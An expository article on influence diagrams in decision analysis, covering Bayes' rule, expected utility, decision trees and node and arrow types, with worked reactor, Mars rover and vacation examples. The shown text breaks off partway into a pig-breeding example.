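# Influence diagrams and the decision to consult a person

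## Expected utility, decision trees and the origin of the diagram

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent what a decision-maker can choose, what they are uncertain about and what they value. Its arrows show how these depend on one another and what the decision-maker will know when they choose. Once an analyst adds probabilities and a measure of value, a computer can work out the best course of action.

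Decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) devised the influence diagram in the 1970s. It is now a standard tool of decision analysis, which applies the mathematics of belief and preference to practical choices. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) cites a large diagram that models the care of newborn babies with jaundice at a public hospital in Madrid. Influence diagrams can also represent the choice by a physician, a firm or a robot to ask somebody else for a judgement before acting.

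The calculation behind the diagram is older than the diagram, and most of it fits into one small problem about a nuclear reactor.

### Probability as a degree of belief

In decision analysis, a probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a particular person believes something, given the information they have. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) contrasts this with the view that a probability is a frequency, such as the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses. It gives the example of the discovery of a room-temperature superconductor before the year 2000. There is no series of such events to count, so a frequentist will not give a probability, but somebody deciding about research funding still needs one. Most major decisions depend on one-off events like this. Because a probability in this sense is always a particular person's,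 two careful experts may put different numbers into the same graph, though their numbers will generally converge as data come in.

A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A for someone who has learned B. Bayes' rule gives the way to compute it when the available numbers run in the other direction:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

Take the reactor problem that Bielza and colleagues use. An electric utility is thinking of building a reactor of advanced design. It gives probability 0.660 to success, 0.244 to a limited accident and 0.096 to a major one. It can test the components first, and the result will be bad, good or excellent. Excellent results turn up with probability 0.818 if the reactor is going to succeed, 0.147 if it is heading for a limited accident and 0.250 if it is heading for a major one. Suppose the result is excellent:

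P(excellent) = 0.660 × 0.818 + 0.244 × 0.147 + 0.096 × 0.250 = 0.600

P(success | excellent) = 0.660 × 0.818 / 0.600 = 0.900

The firm's belief in success has risen from 0.66 (its prior probability) to 0.90 (its posterior probability). The calculation would be the same if the report came from an engineer instead of a test rig, provided the firm could say how often that engineer reports "excellent" in each of the three cases.

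Two quantities are independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent, given a third, if this holds for anyone who already knows the third. In *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, Shenoy (2009) describes a physician who suspects a disease. The disease tends to cause a pathological state, which tends to cause a symptom. Seven in ten patients with the state show the symptom, whether or not they have the disease. A physician who knows that the state is present therefore learns nothing more about the disease from the symptom, though the symptom would be evidence of the disease to a physician who did not know this.

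Mistakes about conditional independence can be expensive. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, recounts that the accepted 1956 model of bidding for contracts implicitly assumed that rivals' bids give a bidder who knows their own bid no further information about the contract's value. Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the error in 1971, after it had cost oil companies many millions of extra dollars on leases along the Gulf Coast. Every bid is a guess at the same unknown value, so the bids are independent only for someone who knows that value. The highest bidder therefore has some reason to think that it guessed too high.

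Observation can create a dependence as well as remove one. A cold and an allergy to cats are unrelated in a person who feels well. But once a visitor to a friend's house starts to sneeze, scratches on the furniture make a cat more likely and therefore a cold less likely.

### Utility and the rule of choice

Utility is a number that expresses how much a decision-maker wants an outcome. It often starts from money or time, but Henrion and colleagues note that pain, years of life and computing effort can go into it too, so long as everything ends up on one scale. The expected utility of an alternative *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *x*, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

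EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) × U(a, x)

The rule is to choose the alternative with the highest expected utility. In the reactor problem, utility is measured as profit in billions of dollars. An advanced reactor yields 12 if it succeeds, −6 after a limited accident and −10 after a major one. A conventional reactor yields 8 with probability 0.98 and −4 with probability 0.02. With no test, the advanced design has an expected value of 5.50 and the conventional one 7.76, so the firm should build the conventional reactor even though the advanced one could earn more.

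Utility need not be proportional to money. If the firm, or its neighbours, regarded a major accident as equivalent to losing 67 billion dollars or more, instead of 10 billion, the advanced design would no longer be the better choice even after an excellent test result. The test could not then change what the firm builds, so it would not be worth the billion dollars it costs. The worth of information therefore depends on how people value the outcomes as well as on the probabilities.

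The rule follows from a set of axioms about consistency among beliefs, preferences and choices. Many people who examine the axioms find them compelling, but some do not. The theory is not meant to describe how people choose, and a large body of psychological experiments has found that they depart from it in persistent ways. Henrion and colleagues argue that these departures make the method useful, just as our poor mental arithmetic makes calculators useful. The comparison is fair, but a calculator's answer still depends on the numbers people enter. Decision analysis replaces one hard judgement about which alternative is best with many easier ones about single events and preferences, and the quality of its results depends on those judgements.

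### Choose, observe, choose again

The firm's real problem has two decisions. It chooses whether to run the test, sees the result if it did, and then chooses what to build. A rover that comes to a field of rocks may be in the same position. It can cross the field or drive around it, but it may also be able to send a picture to an operator first and wait for an answer.

In problems like these the decision-maker needs a policy, which is a rule that specifies which alternative to choose in every state of information they may have when deciding. Building the conventional reactor is a single action, whereas a policy might be to run the test, then build the advanced reactor if the result is excellent and the conventional one otherwise. To find the best policy, an analyst has to work out the later choices before the earlier ones.

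The decision tree is the traditional tool for this. Shenoy traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on games. Each path from the root to a leaf is one complete scenario, with decisions and uncertain events in the order the decision-maker meets them. The tree for the reactor is shown below, without its outermost branches. Square brackets mark decisions, round brackets mark uncertainties, and the figures are expected profits in billions of dollars.

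```
[Test?] 8.13
 |
 +-- no test ------> [Build?] 7.76
 |                     +-- advanced ------> (Outcome) 5.50
 |                     +-- conventional --> (Outcome) 7.76
 |                     +-- nothing -------> 0
 |
 +-- test, cost 1 -> (Result) 9.13
                       |
                       +-- bad, 0.1 -------> [Build?] 7.76
                       |                       +-- conventional --> (Outcome) 7.76
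                       |                       +-- nothing -------> 0
                       |
                       +-- good, 0.3 ------> [Build?] 7.76
                       |                       +-- advanced ------> (Outcome) 0.65
                       |                       +-- conventional --> (Outcome) 7.76
                       |                       +-- nothing -------> 0
                       |
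                       +-- excellent, 0.6 -> [Build?] 10.04

+-- advanced ------> (Outcome) 10.04

+-- conventional --> (Outcome) 7.76

+-- nothing -------> 0
```

The analyst solves the tree from the leaves back to the root, averaging the branches at each uncertainty, weighted by probability, and keeping only the best branch at each decision. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa called this "averaging out and folding back". After an excellent test result, the advanced reactor is worth 0.90 × 12 − 0.06 × 6 − 0.04 × 10, or about 10.04, which is more than the 7.76 the alternative is worth. After a good result it is worth only 0.65, and after a bad one the regulator will not license it, so in both cases the firm chooses the alternative. The average over the three results is 0.6 × 10.04 + 0.4 × 7.76, or 9.13. Subtracting the cost of the test leaves 8.13, compared with 7.76 if the firm goes ahead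 without testing.

A tree is easy to read, and it works well when different branches involve different variables. The "no test" branch, for instance, can leave out the test result. But a tree grows quickly as variables are added. This small problem already has 21 scenarios, and every further variable with two values doubles the number of paths in a full tree. Ten such variables give 1,024 paths, and fifty give more than a million billion.

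A tree also needs its probabilities in the order in which the decision maker learns the facts, and experts seldom think in that order. Engineers can say how often a sound reactor passes a test, but the tree needs the chance of each test result and then the chance that the reactor is sound given that result. Somebody therefore has to apply Bayes' rule before the tree is complete. In Shenoy's medical problem, which has only four variables, this preparation takes 30 of the solution's 59 arithmetical operations.

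### From the Persian Gulf to a published paper

In 1973 the US Defense Intelligence Agency hired the Decision Analysis Group at SRI to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf, measure what the agency's information was worth and see whether the work deserved more resources. In *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, the inventors' own account, Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) write that the region offered too many scenarios for a conventional tree. Allen Miller, a member of the group, invented a graphical convention to deal with this, and Ronald Howard named it the "influence diagram". Its earliest use was therefore to value information for people who had yet to decide. Bielza and colleagues report that the project's first paper was classified.

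At first Miller and his colleagues wanted the diagram mainly to help them draw better trees. In the reactor tree the branch for a conventional reactor appears four times, always with the value 7.76, so an analyst who notices this need solve it only once. Analysts call merging repeated parts in this way coalescence. Miller (1974), in *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, a progress report to the US defence research agency DARPA, called it the key to large problems that would otherwise need a prohibitive number of probabilities. To find the repeated parts, the analyst must first know which uncertainties depend on which. This quickly gets complicated, and Miller's group counted 18 ways in which just three variables can be statistically related. An analyst can keep track of the dependences by drawing a graph with an arrow for each one. Miller titled his internal memorandum of October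 1974 "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams".

According to the same progress report, users of SRI's existing programs still had to work out the probabilities inside a tree themselves. A colleague had defined a small language for having the computer carry out the Bayes' rule steps, but only a highly competent user could write in it, and Miller conceded that a decision-maker without technical training still had no simple way to specify those steps. In 1976 he, Howard, James Matheson and two others delivered a further report to DARPA under the same contract, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*. Shachter counts it among the first full descriptions of influence diagrams. But a year later Merkhofer, Miller and colleagues (1977), in *Decision Structuring Aid*, a report for the US Navy from the same group, still named the tree as the tool that analysts used most often to structure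 decisions.

*Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), the paper that made the diagram widely known, is a reprint of a text that had circulated for more than two decades. The later *Speaking of Decisions* lists it as a private report from 1980, but Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, describes it as a 1981 technical report that interested readers had to track down until *Decision Analysis* published it.

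Howard and Matheson's aim was a single description that computers could process and that people "in all walks of life" could understand. Formal mathematics, they observed, communicates badly with the majority who have no training in it. In their scheme a client and an analyst can first agree on the graph and put in the numbers afterwards, in whatever direction the experts find natural, and the computer does the turning round. The graph also grows by one node for each new variable, where the tree doubles. (The work of solving it can still grow much faster than that.)

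It is harder to judge how well the diagrams met the human half of the aim. Howard and colleagues recall that the diagrams helped analysts, experts and policy-makers talk to one another, but this is the inventors' own recollection rather than a test. A less favourable sign, cited by Bielza and colleagues, is that the diagrams spread only slowly in the medical literature, where decision trees continued to dominate.

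### Bayesian networks

Take away the decisions and the values, and what remains is a Bayesian network: a graph without cycles whose nodes are all uncertainties, each with a probability for every value given the values of its parents, the nodes from which arrows lead directly into it. The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of these entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

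A network needs fewer numbers than a full probability table because each missing arrow represents a claim of conditional independence. For ten two-valued variables, a full table needs 1,023 separate numbers, while a network needs at most 40 if no node has more than two parents.

Bayesian networks became central to research on automated reasoning in the 1980s, and people who took part disagree about how much the work at SRI contributed to them. Judea Pearl, who did much to establish Bayesian networks, argues in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005) that influence diagrams had only a "mild influence" on that research. He holds that influence diagrams, as Howard and Matheson first presented them, lacked a formal basis for the features that make such graphs useful, such as the explicit encoding of independence and efficient inference. Bayesian networks had those features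 by definition. Boutilier, in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence* (2005), credits Howard and Matheson with a substantial impact on the field.

Pearl took part in the history he is judging, but the published record tends to support him on the narrower point. Shachter credits SRI with an early full description of the graphs, after forerunners by Wright in 1921 and Good in 1961, but the works he credits with bringing them to computer scientists are by Pearl, Kim, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter. Boutilier's claim is broader. It includes the use of influence diagrams to model decision making under uncertainty, where a Bayesian network alone is not enough because none of its nodes represents a choice. It also includes less direct influences on the field, which he considers no less important.

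## What each kind of node contains

An influence diagram has nodes for uncertain quantities, as a Bayesian network does, and also for choices and values. Most versions have a separate kind of node for quantities that follow exactly from others. On paper, each node is a shape with a name in it. SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), a textbook for practitioners, treats the node's data as lying "inside" the shape: a list of values or alternatives, a table of probabilities, or a formula.

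The rover that must cross a field of rocks or drive around it is a small example that uses all four kinds of node. It rolls over small rocks but has to move slowly between large ones. Its software classifies the rocks in a camera picture as small or large, and the aim is to lose as few hours as possible. The example and its round figures are invented, but it follows a scenario in Paterson and Fehling's *Decision Methods for Adaptive Task-Sharing in Associate Systems* (2013), who designed a system to manage a fleet of rovers on Mars. In their version, the depth and width of the field are also uncertain, and the system chooses how wide a detour to take.

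```
(Rocks) -----> (Reading) -----> [Route]
   |                               |
   +--------> ((Hours)) <----------+
                  |
                  v
               <Value>
```

Single round brackets mark uncertain quantities, and double round brackets mark a quantity determined by other quantities. Square brackets mark the choice, and angle brackets mark the value. The arrow into Route means that the rover has the reading when it chooses a route. The other arrows show dependencies.

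### Chance nodes

A chance node, usually drawn as an oval, stands for an uncertain quantity. It holds a list of possible values and, for each combination of its parents' values, a probability for every value on the list. The values must cover every case without overlapping, so each set of probabilities adds up to 1.

Rocks has no parents, so one row is enough:

| | small | large |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |

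Reading has Rocks as its parent and needs a row for each size. The software is right with probability 0.8, whichever size the rocks are:

| | Reading "small" | Reading "large" |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks small | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rocks large | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two rows can have different accuracy rates. Software that tends to miss half-buried boulders might be right 95 times in 100 about small rocks but only 60 times in 100 about large ones. The table can only show how the node depends on its parents. If dust spoiled some of the pictures, the analyst would have to add a node for dust as a second parent, and the table would grow to four rows. A chance node with three parents that each have four values needs 64 rows.

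The analyst also decides how finely to divide a quantity. In SmartOrg's running example, a firm called Positronics is bidding for a contract against a rival, Anode. Anode could bid any sum, but the Positronics staff work with three ranges. They give probability 0.35 to a bid below $500,000, 0.50 to one between $500,000 and $700,000, and 0.15 to anything higher. They use a single figure to represent each range ($400,000, $600,000 and $800,000). Using more ranges would be more accurate but would make the problem larger.

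A quantity has to be well defined before anyone can give a sensible probability for it. The textbook's check for this is the clairvoyance test. A quantity passes if a clairvoyant, who can accurately answer any question, even about the future, but has no special expertise, could give its value without asking for clarification. "Production costs" in a given year fails, because the clairvoyant would first need to know which year's dollars to use and whether to include depreciation. "Are the rocks large?" also fails, while "Is the typical rock higher than the rover's axles?" comes much closer to passing.

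Shachter adds that once the decision-maker treats a quantity as observed, its node has only one possible value left. Anyone who is unsure of what they have seen should therefore add a separate node for the report and treat the report as observed. This is why Rocks and Reading are two nodes. The rover observes a reading, which may be wrong, and remains uncertain about the rocks.

The probabilities in a chance node should not be adjusted for caution. An engineer who is afraid of losing time among boulders might enter a probability of 0.6 for large rocks when their real estimate is 0.4. SmartOrg warns that "conservative" estimates of this kind misstate the uncertainty and often distort the results in unexpected ways. If long delays are especially bad, the engineer should record that in the value node, where other people can see it and argue with it.

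### Deterministic nodes

Hours is a deterministic node, which analysts usually draw as a double oval. Its table has one entry for each combination of route and rocks, and no probabilities:

| | Rocks small | Rocks large |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Detour | 8 hours | 8 hours |

Despite the name, a deterministic quantity may still be uncertain. In Shachter's example, two coin spins decide the prize in a contest. Someone who has seen both spins knows the prize, but someone who has not may well be unsure of it. Suppose a contestant wins if the coins match and both coins are fair. Her chance of winning is one half before the spins and still one half after she has seen one of them. All of the prize's uncertainty comes from its parents, the two spins. Similarly, a rover that crosses the field will take 4 hours with probability 0.6 and 20 hours with probability 0.4, though neither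 probability appears in the table for Hours.

The function also gives certainty in only one direction, from inputs to output. In another of Shachter's examples, the state of parts such as an intrusion detector's sensor and a shared power supply fully determines whether the detector works. An engineer who finds the detector dead still has to work out what has failed, because several combinations of failures would have the same result.

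A function can be a formula instead of a table. If Positronics bids $500,000, its profit is $500,000 minus its costs when Anode bids more, and zero when Anode bids less. In larger studies, the function is often a spreadsheet that calculates revenue, costs and tax year by year.

Making a node deterministic is a strong claim. In the Hours table, a crossing over small rocks takes exactly four hours. If the time also varied with the grip of the soil, the analyst could turn Hours into a chance node with its own probabilities, or keep it deterministic and add another parent. Paterson and Fehling take the second approach, making the rover's speed in the field a function of the rocks and of traction, which is uncertain.

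### Decision nodes

The rectangle for Route contains only the two alternatives, cross and detour. It has no probabilities because the analyst is not forecasting what the rover will do. The calculation selects one of the alternatives once the other nodes are complete.

SmartOrg advises analysts to list alternatives that differ significantly, and concedes that a complete list is impossible except for the simplest problems. Solving the diagram therefore gives the best of the listed alternatives, which may be much worse than the best thing to do. For instance, Paterson and Fehling suggest that their system might also include the option of waiting for a satellite to pass over and map the field again. If the list contains only "cross" and "detour", solving the diagram cannot give waiting as the answer.

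A decision node may contain only what the decision-maker controls. A firm can set a price and let the market determine how much it sells, or set the volume and let the market determine the price. It cannot normally set both, so only one of them can be a decision node. The textbook recommends the version that people find natural and for which they can most easily judge the probabilities.

An ordinary decision node also has the same alternatives on every occasion, but in real choices the available alternatives often vary. In the reactor example, the regulator forbids the advanced design after a bad test result, so the tree could simply leave it out. In an influence diagram, Bielza and colleagues keep the design as an alternative but assign it a value of −M, where M is very large, whenever the result is bad, so that it is never the best choice in that case. This gives the right answer but makes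 the diagram less clear, since a legal ban now looks like an enormous financial loss and the value node needs the test result as an extra parent. They also describe a method that avoids this, in which the analyst stores a small tree inside the decision node, listing the alternatives available in each situation.

### Value nodes

The value node holds the utility function, which gives a number for every combination of its parents' values. For the rover, utility is minus the hours:

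| Hours | 4 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −4 | −8 | −20 |

The minus sign is there because the rule is to maximise expected utility and the rover should minimise time.

The value node must depend on everything that the decision-maker cares about for its own sake. Shachter describes an investor whose satisfaction depends only on her profit. If she would give up some profit to own companies that she likes for other reasons, her choice of stocks must become a second parent of her satisfaction. The rover's value node has Hours as its only parent, so wear on the wheels does not count. Paterson and Fehling recognise that a Mars mission must trade the safety of its rovers against scientific knowledge, but in the rock-field scenario they too count only the total time. This simplification is harmless in a demonstration, but on a real mission it could lead the system to wear out a rover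 to save an hour.

Some diagrams have several value nodes, whose values the analyst adds together. Bielza and colleagues use the standard example of an oil prospector who can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill. One value node depends only on whether he tests, and the other depends on whether he drills and how much oil there is. If there are three possible amounts of oil, the two nodes' functions have 2 + 6 = 8 entries in total, while a single function would have 12.

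Values can be added only if the value of one part does not depend on the other. This holds when the value is minus the number of hours, since an hour of waiting lowers it as much as an hour of driving. But suppose the rover only had to arrive within ten hours. A three-hour wait would then do no harm before a four-hour crossing, but would make the rover too late if it came before an eight-hour detour. The analyst would have to add up the hours in a deterministic node and make the total the parent of a single value node.

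### Symbols, sizes and levels of detail

There is reasonable agreement about ovals and rectangles, but none about the shape of the value node:

| | Chance | Deterministic | Decision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielza and colleagues | oval | not among their three types | rectangle | diamond |
| Shachter | oval | double oval | rectangle | rounded rectangle |
| SmartOrg | oval | double oval | rectangle | octagon or double octagon |
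| Paterson and Fehling | circle | double circle | square | octagon |

SmartOrg uses a single octagon for a value that remains uncertain even when its parents are known, and a double octagon for a value that its parents fully determine. Shachter assumes that a value node is always fully determined by its parents. This assumption makes little difference, because an analyst can move any remaining uncertainty into a chance node and make that a parent of the value node. In Analytica, a commercial modelling program, the value node is called an "objective".

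The number of nodes in a diagram is a poor guide to the size of the problem. Paterson and Fehling's general diagram represents the state of the machine's surroundings with a single node, World, and they note that each node in the diagram can be a "super-node" standing for many variables. A super-node that combined ten two-valued variables would have 1,024 possible values, and any chance node with it as a parent would need at least that many rows in its probability table.

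Howard and Matheson describe a problem at three levels: relation, function and number. In their terms, it is a relation that profit depends on revenue and cost, and a function that profit equals revenue minus cost. The number level supplies the figures. For the rover, the five-node drawing shows the relations. The functions include the rule that utility is the negative of the hours, and the assumption that the software is equally reliable for both sizes of rock. The numbers are 0.4, 0.8 and the hours for each route. Bielza and colleagues distinguish only two levels, a qualitative one (the graph) and a quantitative one (everything else).

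The separation is useful because people can change one level without changing the others. If a new survey cut the probability of large rocks from 0.4 to 0.1, the drawing and the functions would stay the same. But the average crossing time would fall from 10.4 hours to 5.6, and crossing would become better than the eight-hour detour. The drawing alone is therefore not enough to determine which way the rover should go.

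### One party's decision is another's uncertainty

Whether a variable is a decision or an uncertainty depends on whose diagram it is. Shachter illustrates this with a screening test for a disease. A patient who takes the test will see the result and then choose a treatment, so in her diagram Treatment is a rectangle with a list of alternatives. A health care provider deciding whether to offer the test draws almost the same graph, but the patient chooses the treatment, so Treatment is an oval containing probabilities. The provider has to estimate how likely patients are to accept treatment after a positive result, and how likely they are to ask for it after a negative one.

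A provider who left Treatment as a rectangle would be assuming that patients always do what the provider considers best. If many of them refuse treatment, the calculation would overstate the test's value. SmartOrg's general rule is that a diagram has a single decision-maker, who makes every decision by the same measure of value. The rule also applies to a rover that can send its picture to an operator on Earth. The operator chooses what to answer, but in the rover's diagram that answer is a chance node, with a table of how often it is right.

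## How the arrows are read and what is known at each decision

The arrows in an influence diagram all look alike, but their meaning depends on the kind of node they enter. An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities in that node may vary with the value of the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a deterministic node or a value node means that the node at the tail is an input to the function. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker will know the value at the tail when they choose. Bielza and colleagues call these conditional, functional and informational arrows, and the rover's diagram has some of each:

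| Arrow | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks → Reading | conditional | The chance of each reading varies with the size of the rocks |
| Rocks → Hours and Route → Hours | functional | The rocks and the route together fix the time |
| Hours → Value | functional | Utility is minus the hours |
| Reading → Route | informational | The rover has the reading when it chooses a route |

An informational arrow changes which policies are possible, but it adds no table of numbers. Without a reading, the rover would have only two policies, cross and detour. With a reading it has four, because it can choose either route after "small" and either route after "large".

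### Missing arrows

A conditional arrow allows for dependence but does not require it. Suppose the rover's software were useless and reported "small" half the time, whatever the rocks were like. The diagram would still be correct with the arrow from Rocks to Reading and 0.5 in every cell of the table. But deleting the arrow would rule out any dependence between the two, whatever numbers someone entered later. Shachter therefore describes the graph's assertions about independence as strong and those about dependence as weak.

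Several arrows are missing from the rover's diagram, and each absence is a claim that could be wrong. There is no arrow from Route to Rocks because choosing a route does not change the rocks. There is also no arrow from Reading to Hours, which means that once the route and the size of the rocks are fixed, the reading has no further effect on the time. If the rover drove more slowly whenever its software reported large rocks, this second claim would be false and the diagram would need that arrow.

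Shachter gives the example of an experimental drug that several patients have taken. If an analyst draws the patients' recoveries as separate ovals with no connection between them, a doctor using the diagram can learn nothing about the next patient from the earlier results. Adding a node for how well the drug works, with an arrow from it to each recovery, fixes this. The oil companies' costly error about rival bids was of the same type. Such errors are easy to overlook because a missing arrow leaves nothing on the page for a reader to question.

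An extra conditional arrow means more probabilities to estimate and more computing, but the answer can still be right. An extra informational arrow, which points into a decision, does more harm. It implies that the decision-maker will know something they won't, so the best policy in the diagram may be impossible to follow.

### The vacation and the forecast

Shachter uses a small diagram to correct common misreadings. In it, someone has to put down a deposit on a vacation activity. Her favourite activity in good weather would be a poor choice in bad weather, and she can get a long-range forecast before she pays.

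```
(Weather) ------> (Forecast) ------> [Activity]
    |                                    |
    +--------> <Satisfaction> <----------+
```

The weather comes last, after the forecast and the booking, so the diagram should not be read from left to right as a flow chart. The arrow runs from Weather to Forecast because the analyst has put the probabilities in terms of how often forecasters predict rain when rain is on its way, which is a natural way to ask the question. When she books, she knows only the forecast, which has an arrow straight into the decision. The path from Weather to Activity does not mean that she knows the weather at that point.

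A decision tree shows the order in which the decision-maker learns things, so to turn this diagram into a tree, an analyst would first have to use Bayes' rule to reverse the arrow between Weather and Forecast.

Another common mistake is to ask what a decision "depends upon" and draw an arrow from each answer. A good choice of activity depends on the weather, on how much she enjoys each activity and on everything else in the diagram. But an arrow from Weather to Activity would mean that she knew the weather for certain when she booked, and the calculation would overstate how much she could expect to enjoy herself. (The amount of the overstatement is a useful figure in its own right, because it is what a perfect forecast would add to the one she has.)

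An arrow between two uncertainties means that knowledge of one is relevant to knowledge of the other, which can be true even when neither affects the other. The word "influence", in the name that Howard and Matheson made familiar, has probably confused some readers about this. Howard later preferred the word "relevance".

### Arrows and causes

Some arrows do represent causes, and it matters which. In another of Shachter's examples, a vehicle needs a full tank to complete its mission, and a gauge shows whether the tank is full. Here are two ways to draw this:

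```
(Gauge) <------ (Tank) ------> (Mission)

(Gauge) ------> (Tank) ------> (Mission)
```

The two diagrams are equivalent as descriptions of belief. In both, the gauge is evidence about the mission, except to someone who already knows the state of the tank. An analyst could assign probabilities in each diagram so that both give exactly the same predictions.

The difference appears when somebody can intervene. To represent an intervention, the analyst turns the uncertain node into a decision and deletes the arrows that enter it. If this gives the right answer for every node, the network is causal. Only the upper network meets this condition. There, taking control of the gauge cuts it off from the tank, so forcing the needle to "full" has no effect on the mission. In the lower network, the arrow from Gauge to Tank remains, so moving the needle would appear to fill the tank.

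The arrows that leave a decision node are not a complete record of what the decision affects, even though the decision is under somebody's control. Heckerman and Shachter show this in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) with a bet on a coin toss. The coin is fair, and the person who tosses it does not know the bet. The chance of winning is one half whichever side is bet on, so a diagram with no arrow from Bet to Win is valid. Yet the bet affects whether the bettor wins, because on any particular toss one choice wins and the other loses.

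This does no harm to someone who only wants to choose a bet. But suppose she has bet on heads and lost, and wants to know whether she would have won on tails. She cannot work this out from the diagram as it stands, but she can if the analyst adds a chance node for the coin and makes Win a deterministic function of Bet and Coin. The diagram is then in canonical form, meaning that every uncertain quantity a decision can affect is a descendant of that decision and is deterministic, so all the uncertainty is in nodes that no decision can affect.

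The rover's diagram is already in canonical form because Route affects Hours, which is deterministic, and does not affect Rocks. If the rover crosses the field and takes 20 hours, an operator can infer that the rocks were large and that the detour would have saved 12 hours. If the soil's grip also mattered and the analyst accounted for it by making Hours a chance node, the operator could no longer be sure of such comparisons. Giving soil its own node would preserve them.

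Canonical form also lets a decision maker ask a clairvoyant more questions. A patient cannot sensibly ask before treatment whether she will recover, since the answer may depend on what she chooses, and an arrow from Recovery to Treatment would complete a loop. But she can ask whether she would recover with the treatment and whether she would recover without it. An analyst can put a value on the answers, and therefore on any test that gives partial information about them.

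The extra nodes can require more probabilities. Heckerman and Shachter describe a physician who recommends for or against a drug that the patient may or may not take. An ordinary diagram needs two probabilities, one for each recommendation. Canonical form adds a node for the type of patient, who may follow the advice, do the opposite, always take the drug or never take it. This node requires three probabilities. In general, a quantity with *c* values that depends on a decision with *a* alternatives can need a node with up to cᵃ values, or 625 for five values and four alternatives.

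Nobody can observe the patient's type directly, either, because the physician cannot give both recommendations to the same patient on the same occasion. Heckerman and Shachter report that, in their experience, decision-makers are comfortable with simple questions about what would have happened, but they concede that assessing the probabilities can be confusing. If a study's only aim is to find the best policy, the ordinary diagram is enough.

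### Several decisions

No path of arrows in an influence diagram may lead back to where it started, and a diagram with several decisions has to satisfy further conditions. gamma-opt's software documentation, *Influence Diagram*, prevents such loops by numbering the nodes and allowing arrows only from lower numbers to higher ones. A diagram can still represent variables that affect each other, such as price and quantity sold. Shachter gives each period its own nodes, so that this month's price affects this month's quantity, which affects next month's price.

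A path of arrows must also pass through all the decisions, so that their order is clear. Bielza and colleagues call this the sequencing constraint. In the reactor problem, the path runs from the decision to test, through the test result, to the decision about what to build.

The remaining condition is no-forgetting. At each decision, the decision-maker remembers every earlier decision and everything they knew when they made it. A firm that has tested its components still knows that it did so when it decides what to build.

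Under these conditions, the decisions divide the uncertain quantities into groups that Shachter calls decision windows. A quantity belongs to a window according to when the decision-maker observes it. With *m* decisions there are *m* + 2 windows, some of which may be empty. For the reactor they are:

| Window | Contents |
|---|---|
| W₀: observed before the analysis begins | none |
| W₁: observed before the decision to test | none |
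| W₂: observed between testing and building | test result |
| W₃: not observed before any decision | how each design would perform |

What the decision-maker knows at decision dᵢ then follows from what they knew at the decision before it:

known at dᵢ = known at dᵢ₋₁, plus dᵢ₋₁ itself, plus Wᵢ

The order of quantities within a window makes no difference. After a hospital admits a patient, for instance, the model is the same whether the staff learn first about the cost of the stay or about an infection. A quantity's window depends on when the decision maker learns its value, not on when the events happened. Oil may have been underground for millions of years, but it belongs in the last window if the prospector cannot see it before deciding whether to drill.

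### Arrows that can be left out

Because of no-forgetting, many informational arrows need not be drawn. The diagram can omit the arrow from the firm's decision to test to its decision to build, since anyone who knows the convention can infer it. Shachter leaves out all such arrows to reduce clutter. Nilsson and Lauritzen's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2000) describes how to restore them by drawing an arrow into each decision from every earlier decision and from everything with an arrow into that earlier decision.

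The analyst can delete other arrows because the information they carry, though available, is useless. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) describes a game in which players take turns adding a ball to an urn or removing one. They all win if the urn is empty at the end. Suppose each player can see how many balls are in the urn and also learns what the previous player did. The previous move doesn't matter to a player who knows the count, so the analyst can delete the arrow from that move without reducing the players' chance of winning.

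An item's arrow into a decision is needed only if the item could still change the probabilities of any value that the decision affects, given the choice itself and everything else the decision-maker knows. An analyst can often determine this from the graph alone, before anyone has estimated any numbers.

In a Markov decision process, almost the whole of the past fails this test. Howard described these processes in 1960, well before the influence diagram. At each step there is a state, the decision-maker sees it and chooses an action, and the state and the action together determine the probabilities for the next state. As a diagram, the process is one small pattern that repeats:

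```
(State 1) -------> (State 2) -------> (State 3) --> ...
    |               ^    |             ^
    v               |    v             |
[Action 1] ---------+  [Action 2] -----+
```

Each step also has a value node, omitted here, for the reward in that period. Its parents are the current state, the action and the next state. The decision-maker remembers every earlier state and action, but once the current state is known, they give no further information about the future. The best action at each step therefore depends only on the current state.

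This is convenient, but it relies on missing arrows. A rover might choose a heading every hour, with its position as the state. If its battery is running down, the distance it has already driven affects how far it can still go, so position alone is not enough and the analyst has to include the battery's charge in the state. The past is also useful if the decision-maker has only imperfect reports of the state, as in a partially observed process.

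### Decision-makers who forget

*Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) gives an example of a decision-maker who receives imperfect reports. A breeder sells a pig after four months for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig, and the breeder may then pay 100 kroner for an injection. The test is positive for 80 per cent of sick pigs and 10 per cent of healthy ones. An injection halves a healthy pig's risk of falling ill in the following month, from 0.2 to 0.1, and raises a sick pig's chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.5.

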